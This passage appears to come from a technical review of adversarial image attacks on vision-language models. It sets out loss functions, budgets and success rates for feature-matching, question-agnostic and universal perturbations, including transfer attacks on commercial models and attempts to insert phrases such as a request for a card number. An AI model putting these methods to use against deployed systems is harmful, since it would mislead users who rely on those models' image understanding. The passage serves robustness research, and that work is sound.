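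Their attack, Mimic and Fool, starts from a completely black image and changes it until its features resemble those of a chosen photograph. Let $f$ be the image encoder, $x$ the photograph and $d$ the number of feature values. The attack looks for an image $z$ that solves

$$\min_{z}\; \frac{1}{d}\,\big\|f(z) - f(x)\big\|^2 .$$

The attack has no perturbation budget, and the resulting image looks like noise to a person. The attack succeeds if the model gives the same answer for $z$ as for $x$. The loss doesn't include a question, so the attacker runs the attack only once per photograph, regardless of how many questions are asked about it.

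Chaturvedi and Garain tested the attack on N2NMN, the model that builds a separate network for each question, using 1,000 photographs and their 5,208 questions from VQA v2. They removed the 1,707 questions for which N2NMN gave the same answer for the black image as for the photograph, because a match on those questions would not show whether the attack had worked. The attack succeeded on 3,049 of the remaining 3,501 questions, or 87.1%.

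Without this step, a plain black image would have had a "success rate" of 32.8%. Keeping the removed questions would have raised the attack's rate to 91.3% if it had also matched the answers to all of them. But the control is incomplete. Among yes-or-no questions, it keeps only those for which the black image produced the opposite answer, so any input that flips the answer counts as a success. Random noise would have been a useful second baseline.

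A variant produces natural-looking images by starting from a photograph of a tray of food and taking fewer, smaller steps, so the result still looks like the tray. After removing 1,713 questions that N2NMN answered identically for the tray and the original photograph, Chaturvedi and Garain measured a success rate of 72.8%. The noise they report corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 11 brightness levels.

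They also ran the targeted attack of Xu and colleagues from the same tray. It produced the wanted answer every time with about half as much noise as the feature attack, but it needs a new perturbed image for each question. It took 8.8 seconds per question, which for the roughly five questions per photograph was slightly longer than the 36.5 seconds the feature attack needed for all of them.

The features don't have to match exactly. The attack also worked on i-RevNet, an invertible image classifier in which two different images can never have identical features. Changing each colour value by at most 2 levels made the network assign the wanted class in 86 of 100 cases, and with a limit of 10 levels it did so in all 100. The copied features are specific to one encoder, though. When Chaturvedi and Garain took 1,000 altered images of a tray made for one captioning model and gave them to another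 with a different encoder, the second model produced only 15 different captions, all suitable for the tray.

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, tested the same idea on Qwen3-VL with small perturbation budgets. Their attack, TokRA, makes every visual vector that enters the language model resemble the vector at the same position in a target picture. They altered 469 photographs and asked four separate questions about each. They counted an attack as a complete replacement only if the model named the target's main object, confirmed that this object was present and said the original object was absent. Another language model judged the replies.

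TokRA achieved complete replacement for 38.2% of the photographs at 4/255 and 64.4% at 8/255. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar compared it with perturbations computed to make the model name the target when asked for the main object. This second attack's rate stayed at about 24% even when they raised the budget from 4/255 to 16/255. At 4/255 it did better than TokRA only on the question about the main object, which was almost identical to the one used to compute the perturbations. Copying the visual input carried over better to the other questions, as the visual-damage view predicts.

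An attack that copies the target image incompletely can mislead the model on some questions but not others. At 4/255, the model confirmed the target object in 80.6% of cases, twice the rate of complete replacement. Even some successful attacks left parts of the original scene intact. After one attack meant to replace a dog with a cat, the model described the tabby cat from the target image lying on the stone steps from the dog's photograph. It would then answer a question about the animal incorrectly but might still answer one about the steps correctly.

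### Random questions and the output of the Q-Former

QAVA, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the NAACL conference in April 2025, pushes the visual features away from their original values instead of towards those of another picture. It acts on the output of the Q-Former, which in InstructBLIP also receives the question, so the attacker has to supply one. QAVA uses random questions from the VQA v2 validation set, whether or not they suit the picture.

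Let $Q(f(x), t)$ be the Q-Former's output for image $x$ and question $t$. With $N$ random questions, the attack solves

$$\max_{x'}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\; \frac{1}{32\cdot 768}\,\big\|Q(f(x'),t) - Q(f(x),t)\big\|^2$$

within a budget of 8/255. The attacker searches by projected gradient descent, comparing the Q-Former's outputs for the clean and the altered image at every step. The random noise at the start is essential here, because without it the two outputs would be identical and the gradient would be zero.

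The loss compares the module's output with its own earlier output, so the attacker needs neither a correct answer nor the language model.

Zhang and colleagues compared this loss with the usual one, which pushes the model's answer away from the original. These are the VQA scores of InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B on their 50-question test set:

| Questions used in the attack | Loss on the answer | Loss on the Q-Former's output |
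|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.00 | 78.00 |
| 1 random question | 62.81 | 45.70 |
| 5 random questions | 58.46 | 43.59 |
| 10 random questions | 57.61 | 44.85 |
| 25 random questions | 54.53 | 44.07 |
| All 50 test questions | 42.41 | 44.41 |

With ten random questions, the Q-Former loss lowers the score to 44.85. That is almost ten points below the answer loss with 25 random questions, and only 2.4 points above the answer loss with all the test questions. Adding questions makes little difference to the Q-Former loss, which gives a score of 45.70 with one and 44.07 with 25, while repeated runs vary by about one point. Using the test questions doesn't help either. The Carlini–Wagner version of the attack shows a similar pattern, with a score of 43.16 for one random question and 40.98 for 25.

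Choosing the questions more carefully also gained little. When Zhang and colleagues had MiniGPT-4, another vision-language model, write ten questions about each picture, the score was 43.26, compared with 43.85 for ten random questions of different types. The picture-related questions helped somewhat more in the Carlini–Wagner version, lowering the score from 41.85 to 39.38, but the researchers concluded that the benefit didn't justify the effort of generating them.

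The computation leaves out the language model, so it needs 6.30 GB of graphics memory instead of 32.62 GB. With ten random questions, it took 387 seconds, about 5% of the time for the answer loss with all 50 test questions. Only the attack on the answer to a single question was faster, and it did much less damage.

The 50-question test uses only 32 pictures, so the results on VizWiz, a dataset of photographs taken by blind people and their questions about them, are an important check. The VizWiz test has 8,000 photographs with one question each. An attack on the answer to that question lowered InstructBLIP's score from 33.08 to 10.48. QAVA, which used ten random questions from VQA v2 without knowing the actual one, lowered it almost as far, to 10.69.

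QAVA also worsened responses to requests that aren't questions. Zhang and colleagues asked InstructBLIP for short captions of 500 altered pictures and scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely they match captions written by people. QAVA cut the score from 160.5 to 16.9, whereas the answer loss with ten random questions cut it to 71.4. InstructBLIP's accuracy at naming the objects in ImageNet photographs also fell, from 81.0% to 34.8%.

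### Why unrelated questions are enough

Zhang and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for the effect of irrelevant questions, but their measurements and the design of the models make some explanations more likely than others.

A varied set of random questions may represent the range of questions a user might ask. If so, an attack that uses one random question should be much less effective than one that uses 25. With Vicuna-7B it isn't, but this test can hardly detect a difference, because a model can score about 43 on VQA v2 from the question alone. The attack with one random question already brings the score within three points of that.

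The number of questions could make more difference on the version of InstructBLIP with the FlanT5-XL language model, because its score falls further. One random question lowers the score from 74.54 to 41.54, five lower it to 36.30 and ten to 34.31. With 25 questions it is 35.89, so there is little gain after the first five. In the Carlini–Wagner version of the attack, the score is 20.47 with one question and 10.62 with ten. Using several questions therefore strengthens the attack on this model, but in the main attack a single question accounts for 33 of the 40 points lost with ten.

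The runs with "one question" may already have used a new question at every step. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly redrew the ten questions at each step with Vicuna-7B, the score fell from 44.85 to 41.14, which also suggests that variety has a modest effect.

Another possibility is that the Q-Former loss is simply stronger than the answer loss. This doesn't hold for Vicuna-7B, where the answer loss does slightly better when the attacker knows the test questions. It explains part of the result on FlanT5-XL, where the Q-Former loss lowers the score to 36.11 and the answer loss to 40.91 even with the test questions known. In the Carlini–Wagner version, the scores are 9.61 and 41.95. But on both models, the Q-Former loss does better relative to the answer loss when the questions are unknown. With 25 random questions, its lead in the main attack is about 10 points on Vicuna-7B and 14 on FlanT5-XL.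 This is probably because the answer loss overfits to the questions used in the attack. If the attacker asks for the colour of a bus in a picture without a bus, the perturbation can change that reply without destroying anything that matters for other questions. The Q-Former loss involves no reply, so an attack that uses it can't exploit the language model's reaction to particular words.

That would explain why the answer loss does worse with unknown questions, but a perturbation could still overfit to one question inside the Q-Former. The most likely reason that it doesn't is that all questions depend on the same encoder output. For a small change in the features, the effect on the Q-Former's output is roughly

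$$Q(f(x'),t) - Q(f(x),t) \;\approx\; J_t\,\big(f(x') - f(x)\big),$$

where the matrix $J_t$ describes how sensitive the output is to each feature when the question is $t$. The change in the features, $f(x') - f(x)$, doesn't depend on the question. If $J_t$ is similar for most questions, a perturbation that has a large effect with one of them will have a large effect with the others too. The relevance of the question to the picture then doesn't matter.

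BLIP-2 provides a natural test because, in zero-shot use, Li and colleagues don't give its Q-Former the question. $J_t$ is therefore the same for every question, and drawing random questions has no effect. If Zhang and colleagues used that version, as its scores suggest, their attack on BLIP-2 did not depend on the question. Perturbations computed on BLIP-2 with OPT-2.7B lowered the score of InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B to 44.93, almost the same as the 44.85 from perturbations computed on InstructBLIP itself.

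The match is less close for InstructBLIP with FlanT5-XL, where perturbations computed on BLIP-2 models left scores between 42.37 and 45.64, compared with 34.31 for the direct attack. The details of the model's own Q-Former clearly matter. Its use of the question may be one of them, since Dai and colleagues designed it to extract different features for different instructions. Running QAVA on InstructBLIP with an empty question would separate the question's effect from the others, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

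As a defence, they suggest suppressing the Q-Former's output when a question is unrelated to the picture. This would probably help little, because an attacker could switch to relevant questions, which work at least as well on InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B. The person who later asks about the altered picture will also usually ask a relevant question.

### Leaving out the question altogether

If damaging the encoder's output is enough to mislead the model, the attacker doesn't need a question. Mei and colleagues' VEAttack lowers the cosine similarity between the encoder's patch vectors for the clean image and the altered one. It reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on VQA v2 from 74.5 to 42.9 with a perturbation budget of 2/255, and to 38.4 with 4/255. A score of 42.9 is already about what a model can reach without the image.

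Mei and colleagues compared it with Auto-PGD attacks on the model's output, also at 4/255:

| What the attacker used to compute the perturbation | LLaVA's score on VQA v2 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 74.5 |
| The VQA v2 question itself | 25.3 |
| Encoder features only | 38.4 |
| A request for a caption | 45.9 |
| A question from OK-VQA, another VQA dataset | 53.3 |

When the attacker knew the question, the score fell another 13 points, but an attack built with a different request did less damage than one built with none. Knowing the question pushed the score far below what LLaVA gets without the image, so the attack must have steered the model towards wrong answers as well as hiding the evidence for the right ones. Much of that extra damage may depend on the exact wording of the question, since Bhagwatkar and colleagues recovered most of the lost score on the same family of models by rewording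 it.

Extending the feature attack to the language model brought almost no benefit. When Mei and colleagues also disturbed all of the language model's internal layers, the score for captions of COCO photographs rose from 7.1 to 7.3, slightly worse for the attacker, and the score on another set fell from 6.3 to 5.4. The computation took more than three hours instead of about 50 minutes.

The choice of features to attack matters much more. CLIP encoders produce one vector for each patch of the image and a class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image. Attacking only the class token left LLaVA's VQA score at 50.0, compared with 38.4 when the patch vectors were attacked. This may explain part of the robustness that Cui and colleagues found. Their attacks disturbed the match between the whole image and a text, which CLIP calculates from such a summary vector, but LLaVA receives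 the patch vectors.

How the attacker measures the change makes a similar difference. With Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, the score fell only to 53.6. In Mei and colleagues' results for VQA v2 at 4/255, a third measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, gave a lower score than cosine similarity, 33.2, although they describe cosine similarity as the best choice throughout. A model that withstands one attack on its visual features may therefore be vulnerable to another with the same perturbation limit.

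It is less clear whether the encoder or the alignment module is the better place to attack. Mei and colleagues list a caption score on LLaVA of 79.9 for QAVA and 7.1 for their own method, VEAttack. But the QAVA figures are identical to the ones Zhang and colleagues published for perturbations computed on InstructBLIP and then tried on LLaVA. VEAttack used LLaVA's own encoder, so the comparison is between a transfer attack and one with direct access to part of the model. The output of the alignment module is evidently not always the most vulnerable point. On Qwen3-VL, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar found that matching the features just before the module's learned layers replaced the picture's content in 47.1% of cases, compared with 38.2% when they matched its output.

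### The 2026 attack on the vision encoder

In August 2026, Zini and colleagues attacked the encoders of four newer open models, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 50 gradient steps. The untargeted attack increases the mean squared difference between the encoder's outputs for the original and altered images. The targeted attack reduces the difference between the outputs for the altered image and another, randomly chosen photograph. Each model then described the altered image in one sentence, and a small language model judged whether the description's meaning had changed or, for targeted attacks, whether it matched the target.

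| Model | Untargeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, budget 0.05 | Targeted, budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The budgets are fractions of the full brightness range, so 0.05 is about 13/255 and 0.20 is 51/255. A budget of 51/255 left obvious marks in the attacks of Cui and colleagues. Even the smallest budget is larger than the 8/255 in QAVA's main tests.

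The untargeted rates show that attacking the encoder alone can change how current models describe a picture, but they don't measure how many questions about it would get wrong answers. After an attack, a model may leave the original subject out of its one-sentence description and still correctly answer a question about the background. Zini and colleagues also don't report how often the judge finds a change of meaning when only random noise is added to the picture, so some of the successes may come from ordinary variation in the descriptions.

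The low targeted rates reflect the attack's weakness more than the models' robustness. Quadrupling the perturbation budget barely helped against Granite-Vision and FastVLM and didn't help at all against Phi-3.5-Vision, so perturbation size wasn't the main obstacle. On a model from the same family as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TokRA replaced the content of 66.1% of photographs with a budget of only 8/255. It used 500 steps instead of 50 and matched the vectors by cosine similarity. The two studies define success differently, but TokRA's criterion was strict.

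Attacking only the encoder also takes little compute. The encoder contains between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters of these four models. On Qwen2.5-VL, Zini and colleagues' encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

### When the features change but the answer does not

Mei and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA still named the brand of a computer monitor correctly after they attacked the picture. In *Corrupted but Correct* (October 2026), Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues went further and argued that an attack's success depends on the language model rather than the encoder.

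Researchers tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 200 photographs as "A coconut." with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They first attacked the encoder without a prompt, then refined the perturbation through the full model. The model mentioned a coconut for only 38 photographs. To find out why, they estimated at each layer where "coconut" ranked among the 152,064 entries in the model's vocabulary. At the language model's input, the attack had raised the word's rank by an average of 5,724 places for those 38 photographs and 3,619 for a sample of the others. By the last layer, the word still ranked 3,754 places higher than without the attack for the 38 photographs, but 1,580 places lower for the sample.

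Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder corrupts all the images to a similar degree and that the language model then amplifies or suppresses the result. Their evidence that the corruption is similar is weak. The rise at the entrance to the language model was more than 50% larger for susceptible photographs than for resistant ones. They also classified a photograph as resistant exactly when the first stage, the attack on the encoder, had failed to reach its goal. The two groups therefore differed before the language model processed anything. A simple classifier could largely separate the groups using only the visual vectors, though the researchers point out that this result is partly circular.

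One of their other measurements is suspect. Once the model had written "A", the rank of "coconut" as the next word was exactly 3,488 for all 200 photographs, with or without the attack. Different pictures would normally produce at least slightly different ranks, so this calculation may not have used the image. The experiment also used only one target phrase, for which the attacker had no picture to copy. The results give reason to doubt that shifted features will always produce the attacker's chosen words, but the experiment didn't test whether those features preserve the evidence needed to answer other questions correctly.

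## One perturbation for many images and many questions

An attack on the visual features does not need the question, but the attacker still has to compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation avoids this because the attacker computes one pattern and adds it to images that were not used to compute it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that such patterns exist for image classifiers. Let $k(x)$ be the class that a classifier assigns to image $x$. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ within the budget for which

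$$P_{x}\big(k(x+\delta) \neq k(x)\big) \;\ge\; 1-\eta ,$$

where $x$ is a randomly drawn natural image and $\eta$ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. Later researchers made universal perturbations for object detectors and for networks that recognise actions in video.

For a VQA model $f$, the pattern has to work for most combinations of image and question:

$$P_{x,q}\big(f(x+\delta, q) \neq f(x,q)\big) \;\ge\; 1-\eta .$$

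*Doubly-Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2024) calls this kind of perturbation doubly universal. Its formal definition requires the perturbation to work for every image and every prompt, but its experiments, like those in other papers, measure how often the perturbation works.

CroPA, the attack that also shifts the prompts during the computation, does not produce such patterns. Luo and colleagues tried its perturbations on new images and new prompts together and found success rates "all near 0". They had computed each perturbation for a single image, and suggested using many images instead. They counted a trial as a success only if the model replied with exactly the target text, so the success rates don't show how often the perturbations changed the answer to something else.

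### Disrupting an answer and inserting chosen content

An attack can change a model's reply without inserting the attacker's chosen content. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured separately how often the reply changed and how often the chosen content appeared. For each of seven target phrases, such as "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number", they used 60 questions to compute an image that pushes a group of open models towards the phrase whatever the question. A ready-made network then converted that image into a faint noise pattern with a budget of 16/255.

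The noise pattern depends on the target phrase and the group of models, but not on the picture it is added to. Liu and Lao added each pattern to the same seven photographs and screenshots and asked 15 questions about each result. This gave 6,615 pairs of replies, one about the clean picture and one about the altered picture.

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed noticeably | 66.4% |
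| A judge model found a substantial or complete change in the reply | 46.6% |
| The reply contained anything related to the target phrase | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The reply contained the phrase or a close equivalent | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| The reply contained the phrase itself | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

Liu and Lao put the gap between disruption and insertion at about 90-fold, the ratio of the first row to the third. The first row is a weak measure of damage because it compares the two replies character by character, and the wording of a long reply can change while its meaning stays the same. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the wording changed in every pair, but the judge found a substantial change in only 56.2%. With the judge's figure, the gap is about 62-fold. Liu and Lao checked the judge against another language model, although they call that model a human labeller.

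The overall figures also combine models with very different results. BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the pairs, and none of its replies changed. Across the other three models, the wording changed in more than 99% of pairs, the judge found a substantial change in about 70%, and 1.1% contained some trace of the target.

BLIP-2's result is puzzling, because every group of models used to compute the patterns included it. Liu and Lao suggest that the conversion into noise, the lower image resolution or the Q-Former may have removed the attack's effect. The Q-Former alone can't explain the result, because CroPA forced BLIP-2 to answer "unknown" to around nine in ten questions with the same budget. None of BLIP-2's replies changed across 2,205 pairs, even in wording, which might also mean that they hardly depended on the picture in this set-up.

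The clearest insertions occurred when the target suited the image. When asked to extract the text from a screenshot of Python code, Qwen2.5-VL-3B described a web browser and wrote out the target address. DeepSeek-VL described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an "account number", which Liu and Lao counted as a partial match for "card number". Weaker traces of the targets appeared across a wider range of images. The bill accounted for 13 of the 50 cases and the code for 11, but photographs of a dog and of a K-pop performer accounted for 8 each. A screenshot of a chat accounted for none.

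These rates are not an upper limit on insertion. The network that produces the noise works from a general description of an image's content, so it can easily lose the exact words of a phrase, as Liu and Lao acknowledge. The gap between disrupting replies and steering them to a target is much smaller in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), which studies transfer attacks computed separately for each image. It reports that, on average over four open models, M-Attack steered 14.1% of replies to the target and disrupted 42.6%, while a similar method, FOA-Attack, steered 15.4% and disrupted 45.0%.

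### Corrupting what each patch contributes

Kim, Kim and Kim's attack, Doubly-UAP, only tries to disrupt. It acts on the attention layers inside the vision encoder, where the patches of the picture exchange information before the question can have any effect. In each layer, patch $i$ receives a weighted sum of what all the patches have to offer:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1 .$$

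The value vector $v_j$ holds the information that patch $j$ contributes. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ determines how much of that information reaches patch $i$. An attacker can therefore disturb the information itself or where each patch gets it from.

To attack the value vectors, Kim and colleagues look for the pattern that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L} \mathrm{Loss}\big(V_l(x),\, V_l(x+\delta)\big),$$

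where $V_l(x)$ contains the value vectors of layer $l$ and $L$ is the set of layers under attack. The loss grows as the altered vectors point in a different direction from the originals. They optimise a single $\delta$ over 200,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255. The computation uses no questions, answers or language model.

A preliminary experiment compared the two components in different parts of the encoder. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, when the models named the main object in a picture and when they answered ScienceQA questions:

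| Component and layers | Objects: LLaVA-1.5 | Objects: InstructBLIP | ScienceQA: LLaVA-1.5 | ScienceQA: InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, early | 65.8 | 45.1 | 32.2 | 49.8 |
| Value vectors, early | 65.5 | 62.7 | 32.1 | 50.5 |
| Attention weights, middle | 88.3 | 67.5 | 33.9 | 49.5 |
| Value vectors, middle | 93.6 | 93.7 | 98.2 | 54.9 |
| Both, middle | 91.6 | 87.9 | 33.6 | 53.4 |
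| Attention weights, late | 29.7 | 20.4 | 29.3 | 46.9 |
| Value vectors, late | 36.2 | 66.4 | 29.1 | 52.5 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that value vectors are more vulnerable than attention weights. The difference is clear throughout InstructBLIP's encoder but only in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5's. The final attack uses layers 14 to 17 of the 24 in LLaVA-1.5's encoder and layers 14 to 28 of the 39 in InstructBLIP's.

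The ScienceQA rates appear to count every wrong answer, including those the models would give without an attack. On clean images, LLaVA-1.5 gets 26.6% of these questions wrong and InstructBLIP 45.7%, so most of the attacks did little damage. The exception is the 98.2% rate, which falls to 33.6% when the attack also disturbs the attention weights, and to 33.8% when the loss is mean squared error instead of cosine similarity. Yet both versions are about as good at preventing LLaVA-1.5 from naming objects.

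The main results, which are accuracies on VQA v2, show the same contrast between the models. The middle column gives accuracy under a universal version of Cui and colleagues' attack on the main object.

| Model | Clean images | Universal attack on the main object | Doubly-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 80.0 | 69.6 | 0.3 |
| LLaVA | 56.6 | 43.8 | 2.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 75.6 | 57.7 | 46.8 |

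A score of 0.3 is far below the 43.01 a model can reach from the question alone. Under attack, LLaVA-1.5 repeats meaningless words whatever the question, so the pattern disrupts its ability to generate coherent text as well as its use of the image. The near-zero score therefore doesn't measure how much visual evidence the pattern destroyed.

InstructBLIP's score is more informative, because the model can still process the question and answer in a suitable form. Its fall to 46.8 removes about 88% of what the image contributes, measured against the same baseline of 43.01. Some visual information probably survives, since InstructBLIP still scored between 61.5 and 69.5 on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, where guessing gives about 50.

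An example of the value vectors under attack suggests how one pattern can affect so many pictures. The vectors of different patches become nearly alike, and they also look similar from one picture to the next. If every $v_j$ is close to the same vector $\bar v$, then

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j \approx \bar v$$

for any attention weights, because the weights sum to one. Attention can't recover differences between patches that the value vectors no longer contain. Kim and colleagues show this for selected images rather than measuring it over the whole test set, and in InstructBLIP's encoder the vectors become only partly uniform.

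Value vectors can also help an attacker force a chosen reply, at least for one picture at a time. Mittal and colleagues added a term to CroPA that moves a photograph's value vectors towards those of a picture of the target. This raised the success rate for making BLIP-2 answer "bomb" from 84.3% to 96.9%.

### Training CroPA on mixed images

Mittal and colleagues also tested computing CroPA over several images, as Luo and colleagues had suggested. They tried two ways of mixing the training images to make the perturbation less dependent on any single image. SCMix blends two random crops of an image in equal parts, then adds a faint second image. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

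Their stated goal was a pattern that makes the model give a chosen reply on any image, but all the cross-image results are untargeted. They show how often the attack disrupted the answer:

| Training images | General questions | Image-specific questions | Labels | Captions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 35.0% | 49.2% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 43.6% |
| SCMix | 65.6% | 71.6% | 50.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
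| CutMix | 45.2% | 72.4% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 55.7% |

Both methods helped, which suggests that the unmixed version had overfitted to its training pictures. Mittal and colleagues argue that CutMix is better because it keeps the two pictures in separate regions. But their results favour SCMix, since CutMix scores higher only on image-specific questions, and by less than a point.

The gains are uncertain. Each figure is the best success rate reached at any point in the computation, which favours methods whose results fluctuate. The rates for labels and captions are all multiples of five per cent, so the number of trials may have been small. Mittal and colleagues say they used the untargeted measure because targeted attacks are hard to compare across different models, but this doesn't explain why they left targeted results out of a test across images.

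They conclude that CroPA is fundamentally unsuited to attacks across images because its results are worse than on a single image. That comparison is fair only if both attacks have the same aim. SCMix's rates of 65.6% and 71.6% on the two kinds of question are close to the 62% and 77% of Luo and colleagues' untargeted attack on single images, although the two tests may have used different models. Using several images seems to have closed much of the gap for attacks that only disrupt the answer, but there is no comparable evidence for attacks that insert a chosen reply.

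Training on a fixed set of examples causes the same problem on a larger scale. *Fit the Distribution* (NeurIPS 2025) argues that earlier attacks fail on unseen pairs of images and prompts because they overfit, and proposes fitting the attack to a distribution of inputs instead.

### Altered pictures next to clean ones

Many vision-language models accept several images in one prompt. An attacker may be able to alter only some of them, for example by controlling the advertisements on a web page. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents universal perturbations designed for this situation.

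They compute two patterns on one open model, Mantis-CLIP, using 17,000 training examples and a budget of 12/255. The objective lowers the probability of the correct answer and also disturbs the language model's internal states and attention. Its distinctive part is what they call a contagious loss:

$$L_{\text{ctg}} = -\frac{1}{N_l N_h}\sum_{l,h}\;\sum_{i\in C}\;\sum_{j\in P} A^{(l)}_{h,i,j} .$$

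Here $C$ contains the positions of the text and the clean images, $P$ contains those of the altered images, and $A^{(l)}_{h,i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ in layer $l$ and attention head $h$. $N_l$ and $N_h$ are the numbers of layers and heads. Minimising the loss makes the model attend more to the altered images when it processes the clean ones and the question.

This effect arises in the language model. In a design like this, the encoder processes each image separately, so a clean image's features reach the language model unchanged. The altered images can affect how the clean one is processed only after that point. In a language model that processes its input from left to right, each position can draw only on earlier ones, which may explain why the attack works best when the altered images come first.

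Ishmam and colleagues report an average success rate of 75.8% over seven models and five benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attack in each test. They count any incorrect answer as a success, so these rates probably include many mistakes that the models would have made anyway. The attack succeeded 71.9% of the time on Mantis-CLIP but 79.9% on Qwen-VL-Chat, which was not used to compute the perturbation. A perturbation normally works best on the model used to compute it, so Qwen-VL-Chat may simply make more mistakes on clean images. Results for the earlier attacks don't show whether it does, because two of those attacks had higher success rates on Qwen-VL-Chat than on Mantis-CLIP, while two others, including Doubly-UAP, had lower ones.

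It is also unclear how much the contagious loss contributes. Removing it lowered success on the Mantis-Eval benchmark from 73.4% to 70.3% in one set of results, but success without it was 61.1% in another analysis, apparently on the same test. With the loss, clean positions attended more to altered images whose internal states differed from their own, but the loss directly rewards this attention.

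A wrong answer may come from the altered picture alone, so it doesn't show that the model misread a clean one. In one of Ishmam and colleagues' examples, the question is how many white compact cars are running in all the images, so altering one picture is enough to make the count wrong. In NLVR2, one of the benchmarks, the model judges whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true, so altering two images would leave none clean. Asking only about a clean picture would better test whether altering one picture affects how the model reads the others.

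### A chosen target on closed models

Universal insertion is harder still when the attacker doesn't have access to the model. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attempts it with one pattern per target picture. Adding the pattern to any photograph is meant to make a commercial model describe that photograph as if it were the target.

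The attack computes the perturbation on open image encoders, moving the features of several source photographs together towards those of the target, and relies on the perturbation transferring to other models. Lu and colleagues used 100 targets, with 20 source photographs for each and a budget of 16/255, and tested each perturbation on 30 other photographs. An attack counted as a success if a judge model rated the similarity between the victim model's captions for the altered photograph and the target above 0.3.

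| Model | Photographs used in the computation | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 75.5% | 56.7% |
| Claude | 25.0% | 15.9% |

Going from a perturbation that works on one photograph to one that works on many is a large step. FOA-Attack, which fits perturbations to single photographs, had a 93.0% success rate on GPT-4o with those photographs, but 3.3% when Lu and colleagues applied the same perturbations to new ones. The 3.3% rate also suggests that the judge rarely counts an accidental resemblance as a success.

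A universal pattern made from two source photographs succeeded on 95.0% of those photographs but only 9.0% of new ones. Success on new photographs rose to 27.0% with five source photographs, 42.3% with ten and 61.7% with twenty, while success on the source photographs fell to 85.5%. The benefit of adding photographs had not levelled off at twenty, whereas adding questions to single-image attacks brought little benefit after about ten.

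The pattern can often put part of the target into a caption, such as a cat in the description of an unrelated scene, but it seldom reproduces the whole target. The 0.3 threshold behind these rates is lower than the 0.5 that Kwak and colleagues required for captions, and the average similarity on GPT-4o was 0.27. Lu and colleagues also checked for three keywords that describe each target. On new photographs, GPT-4o's captions contained at least one keyword in 52.0% of cases, at least two in 34.5% and all three in 9.9%. Even FOA-Attack, on the photographs it was fitted to, produced all three only 20.1% of the time. The tests used captions, so they don't show how the models would answer specific questions about the altered photographs.

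### Whether the images share one weakness

When a pattern works on new images, it must exploit something about the model that doesn't depend on the pictures used to compute it. For a small perturbation, the change in the encoder's features is roughly

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \;\approx\; J_x\,\delta ,$$

where $f$ is now the encoder alone and the matrix $J_x$ describes how sensitive the features of image $x$ are to each pixel. To disrupt the features of most images, an attacker needs a $\delta$ for which $J_x\delta$ is large for most $x$. The images must therefore have some sensitive directions in common, but the change that results can differ from one picture to the next.

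Inserting the content of a target picture $T$ is more demanding, because the attacker needs

$$J_x\,\delta \;\approx\; f(T) - f(x)$$

for every picture. The right-hand side depends on $x$, so the same pattern has to move each picture's features by a different amount and in a different direction, or else overwhelm the original content. This helps explain why perturbations that disrupt many pictures may insert little, and why Lu and colleagues needed more photographs to reach new ones.

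There is some evidence that different targets also share useful directions. Lu and colleagues first computed a starting pattern over many targets and then adapted it to each one. On GPT-4o, this raised success on new photographs from 52.0% to 61.7%. The gain was larger with a sixth as many rounds of adaptation, from 25.0% to 54.7%, although computing the starting pattern takes extra work.

A shared weakness of this kind may be specific to one encoder. Kim and colleagues used the same pattern against LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, which have the same encoder, so its success on both is little more evidence than success on one. Lu and colleagues' patterns also work on models whose encoders are unknown, but much less often on Claude than on GPT-4o.

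For models like LLaVA, success across questions adds less evidence than success across images. The image encoder doesn't receive the question, so each new question tests the same damaged features, while a new image tests whether the pattern still works. An average over many questions can also hide answers that the pattern doesn't change, as InstructBLIP's remaining accuracy on POPE suggests.

A universal perturbation can affect different pictures in different ways. *Semantic Router* (2025) describes a single pattern that sends inputs with different meanings to different targets. This requires the model to still distinguish between the inputs after the attack. Doubly-UAP, by contrast, appears to make the features of different pictures more alike.

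## What the attacks show about how image and question are combined

Zhang and colleagues concluded from QAVA that the alignment module, where InstructBLIP first combines image and question, is a weak point of these models. However, a perturbation enters a model only through the pixels, so it reaches the Q-Former as a change in the encoder's features. Let $f$ be the image encoder and $g_q$ everything after it when the question is $q$. For a small perturbation,

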